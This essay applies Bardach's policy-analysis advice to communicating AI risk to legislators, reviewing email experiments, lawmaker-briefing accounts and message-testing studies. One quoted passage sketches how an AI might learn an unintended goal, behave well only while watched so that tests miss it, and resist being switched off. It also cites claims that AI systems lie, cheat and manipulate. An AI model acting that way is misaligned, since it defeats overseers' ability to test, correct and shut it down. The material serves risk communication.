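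In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), narratives raised engagement by 34 percent over the control email, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The result surprised them because efforts to prepare legislators for AI, such as task forces and fellowships, mostly try to supply expertise. The ethical version of the email did as well as the economic one, regardless of party.

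These percentages are relative increases. For every 100 offices that would have engaged with the control email, about 134 would have engaged with a narrative. The article's abstract and the researchers' public summary don't give a margin of error or the share of offices that engaged with the control email. A 30 percent increase could mean going from 1 percent of offices to 1.3 percent, or from 30 percent to 39, so it's hard to say how many more legislators a story would reach.

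The control email was also a weak comparison, because a legislator who is curious about AI has less reason to click on a think tank's home page than on a fact sheet about AI. Some of the increase may therefore come just from offering something on the subject. The comparison between narratives and expert information doesn't have this problem, so it is more useful.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, and so did states that hadn't yet legislated on AI. This limits email as a way to inform policymakers, because a legislature that meets for one month a year probably needs the help most but is less likely to respond.

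AI may also have been a less partisan subject then. *How new issues become polarized* (2026) examines state AI policy from 2019 to 2022, when states considered more than 150 pieces of legislation, for lessons about cooperation between the parties. The same emails might divide legislators by party today.

None of this tests Bardach's advice directly, because his "story" is the analysis put in an order people can follow. In that sense, an expert-information email could be a better story than a narrative. The Williams case shows that facial recognition can get an innocent person arrested, but it doesn't compare a ban with alternatives such as a rule that police must find other evidence first. In the Medicare memo, the break-in is a narrative, but the story in Bardach's sense is the argument for a three-day deadline. The experiment suggests that opening with the break-in wouldn't lose the reader's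 attention, but it doesn't suggest that the break-in would help the minister choose between the alternatives.

### After the click

A click is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, and it may have come from an aide. Research on subjects other than AI comes closer to measuring what legislators understand and do. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* examined legislators' beliefs about how proposals would affect public finances. Their beliefs were inaccurate and biased, but became more accurate when they received expert research, and their positions on the proposals then matched those beliefs more closely.

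Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes a field experiment in which the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed state legislators on pending bills. The briefings made them more likely to cosponsor the bills, and their office mates changed their behaviour too as the information spread. The effect on office mates is close to what Bardach wanted from an explanation, since they presumably heard the case from a colleague who could repeat it.

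Neither study of expert information is about AI, but both give some reason to think a good briefing can change legislators' beliefs and actions. The comparable evidence on narratives is mostly about attention. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails to legislators. In the first two trials, legislators clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. An AI researcher could try this, but would still have to argue for a policy afterwards.

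### How much does length matter?

*Write shorter messages* (Rogers and Lasky-Fink, 2020) reports an experiment that asked 7,002 American school board members to complete a survey. Half got a 127-word email and half got a 49-word one. Of those who got the short email, 4.8 percent clicked on the survey link, compared with 2.7 percent for the long one. When Rogers and Lasky-Fink described the two emails to 148 other people, 67 percent expected the longer one to do better.

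Readers may have judged how much work the survey would be by the length of the email. Behavioral Scientist's *When Writing for Busy Readers, Less Is More* describes a separate study in which 29 percent of people who saw the short email thought the survey would take less than five minutes, compared with 15 percent of those who saw the long email for the same survey.

School board members hold public office, so the result is reasonably relevant to policymakers. But the email asked for a small favour, and the five sentences that Rogers and Lasky-Fink cut were mostly about how busy and important board members are. A policy memo has few sentences like that, so a writer who keeps cutting will soon be removing reasons and doubts. The experiment is a good argument for cutting the jargon in the Medicare memo's first draft, but not for cutting the warning about slow detection.

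Rogers and Lasky-Fink also tested simpler language, though on parents. They and two colleagues rewrote the truancy notices for 130,000 Californian students, lowering the reading level from tenth grade to fifth grade. They estimate the new letters were 40 percent more effective at reducing absences over the following month. The new letters were also shorter and friendlier, so plain wording may explain only part of the improvement.

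### What people who brief lawmakers report

leticiagarcia (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes briefing British parliamentarians for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI systems. The briefings took place between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Some 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools like ChatGPT for basic tasks. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not very good ones.

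One in three of these lawmakers later supported the campaign publicly, acknowledging the concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for targeted regulation. People had told ControlAI at the start that lawmakers would never support such strong wording.

Much of leticiagarcia's advice resembles Bardach's. She advises speakers to replace jargon with plain explanations, and to explain how AI systems work before claiming that some of them can scheme. She also advises giving lawmakers something to repeat, because a parliamentarian who backs a campaign will have to defend it in their own words, and can't just say "It was a compelling pitch from nice people." Bardach's police chief is in the same position. One of ControlAI's repeatable lines is "AI is grown, not built." Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI system learns from data, and even its developers understand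 little of what happens inside it.

The one-in-three figure is impressive but hard to interpret, because there was no comparison group and lawmakers who agreed to a 45-minute briefing were probably more receptive than most. The briefings relied on authority as well as clarity. Speakers showed lawmakers a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and company heads said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This is a sensible way to get a busy person to listen, but a lawmaker who signs because Geoffrey Hinton did may still be unable to explain to Bessie how AI would cause extinction.

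*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses an earlier round of 50 to 70 meetings that Akash, then at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, held with congressional staff in Washington in May and June 2023. Staffers were more open-minded than Akash expected, and very short of time. Around the same time, Akash wrote a response of more than 20 pages to a government consultation, and later wished it had been much shorter. About 10 percent of offices were considering AI legislation, but only about four staffers both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help.

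In both accounts, politeness makes success hard to judge, because staffers don't tell visitors that a meeting wasted their time. Both advocates therefore looked for signals that required some effort or risk from the other person, such as an introduction to a colleague or public support. These are better signals than a click, but they measure agreement. Asking a lawmaker to explain the argument back would be a better test of understanding.

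### The message that mobilises people may be the wrong one

Campaigners who want the public to put pressure on policymakers also have to choose which AI risk to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This format kept people from rating everything highly, but the results only rank the messages against one another.

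Jobs ranked first among the themes, children second, and existential risk last. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but the detailed results show it worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages that told a story could also do badly. A one-line account of an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real scored so low that it reduced the average for the whole mental health theme.

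Respondents chose messages on a screen, and the test didn't check whether they would sign a petition or contact a representative. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so the top theme may lead to less political action than its score suggests. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations and were looking for a strategy to mobilise the public. ControlAI's experience seems to conflict with the test's result on extinction risk, but a lawmaker in a long meeting can ask questions, unlike a respondent reading a single sentence.

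Even a perfect ranking of messages wouldn't be enough for an analyst to decide what to write, because the message that wins the most support may not be the analyst's conclusion. Suppose an analysis finds that the main danger is developers losing control of AI systems during testing. A campaign about jobs might win more support, but the government might reasonably respond by funding retraining, which would do nothing about testing.

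Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for measures that also reduce the larger risks. That could work where one measure addresses both, such as creating a regulator with the power to inspect AI companies. It works badly where the two need different remedies, and lawmakers may lose trust in an advocate whose real worry turns out to be something else. leticiagarcia thinks an advocate who believes in the extinction risk does nobody "any favours by concealing that fact". Akash usually included loss of control in a longer list of threats, and in hindsight would have emphasised it more. An analyst can reasonably lead with whichever true reason is easiest to grasp, as long as it really is a reason for the recommendation.

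### How simple is too simple?

*KISS AI Safety* (for "Keep It Simple, Stupid"), a short post, argues for dropping all jargon when talking to the public. Its four-sentence pitch says that big companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines smarter than people, that nobody understands how the machines work, that the evidence so far is that they lie, cheat and manipulate, and that if that stays true, people will lose control of their future or die. The post bases its case for this approach on the author's own experience of using it. It also challenges readers to explain the greenhouse effect in four sentences, and one commenter did so.

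The pitch is easy to follow and repeat, but it would fail the grandmother test. Bessie asks "So, what's the answer?", and the pitch's four sentences describe only a problem. They also don't explain how machines that lie could lead to everyone's death, the step a sceptic would most want to understand. The easiness effect makes that gap riskier, since some listeners will find the pitch more convincing simply because they can follow it.

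Filling in the missing step with simple words doesn't help much. Consider this attempt:

> We train the machine by rewarding good results, but it might learn a goal slightly different from the one we intended. Then it would have a reason to behave well while we watch, so our tests wouldn't show the difference. By the time we noticed, we might not be able to switch it off.

Every word is easy, but the listener has to keep about five ideas in mind, most of them new, and the conclusion depends on all of them. The writer has to cut long words and also any ideas the recommendation doesn't need. For a law on reporting incidents, it may be enough to say, without a theory of AI goals, that AI systems sometimes do things their developers didn't intend and that developers can take weeks to notice.

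Sometimes an explanation has to get longer. leticiagarcia quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that failed explanations often go back only one step towards what the listener already knows, when they need to go back two or more. One parliamentarian told ControlAI that a company's board would stop any system with unacceptable risks. Others assumed that an AI system does only what an engineer programmed it to do. A speaker with a fixed four-sentence pitch might never discover either belief.

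Films raise a similar difficulty. *KISS AI Safety* recommends the *Terminator* comparison because people already know the idea of machines escaping human control. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make AI takeover seem like something for superhero villains. leticiagarcia also met people who thought a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. The comparison is probably a quick way to introduce loss of control, but the speaker may then have to spend time explaining that the danger doesn't depend on an evil robot.

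For policymakers, the lack of a concrete proposal may be a bigger obstacle than the wording. In 2023, many staffers asked Akash for draft legislation, but Akash had none to show them. In a 2025 comment on leticiagarcia's account, Akash wrote about increasingly meeting policymakers who understood the problem at least a little but were confused about what to do. Anyone drafting a bill has to specify which agency would act, which companies the rules cover and what happens to those that ignore them. Drafting therefore exposes gaps that a short pitch can hide, and the result gives a busy office something to work with. The legislator who introduces the bill will still need a plain explanation of it.

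### Has AI governance taken up Bardach's handbook?

There are signs that Bardach's approach works for AI policy, but more for its analysis than for its storytelling. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) cite the 2023 edition of Bardach and Patashnik's handbook as part of a tradition in which analysts work for a client, define a problem, and judge alternatives against criteria. Their tool scores how strongly an AI policy relates to each of five goals, including safety, national security and antitrust. It neither estimates whether a policy would work nor recommends one, so a user who followed the Eightfold Path would still have to project the outcomes, decide and tell the story.

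Carvão and colleagues also object that the tradition assumes well-defined problems, stable causal models and identifiable alternatives, and that AI changes too fast to meet those conditions. This is a serious objection to step five, because it's hard to project what a rule will do when the systems it covers may be very different in a year. It is less convincing against the method as a whole, since Bardach expected analysts to revise their early steps.

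*Want to upskill in AI policy?*, a list of 57 resources that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours developed with its advisors, doesn't name Bardach or the handbook. It suggests practising by writing a short summary of a think tank report and a response to it. The advocates who briefed lawmakers mention other books. Akash prepared with books about Congress such as *Master of the Senate*, and leticiagarcia recommends two guides to British politics and Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.

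These few examples can't show how many people in AI governance know the method. Some probably learned it in a public policy degree, while others seem to have learned parts of the "tell your story" step by trial and error. Akash, for example, started bringing a printed one-page summary only halfway through the Washington meetings and regretted not doing so from the start.
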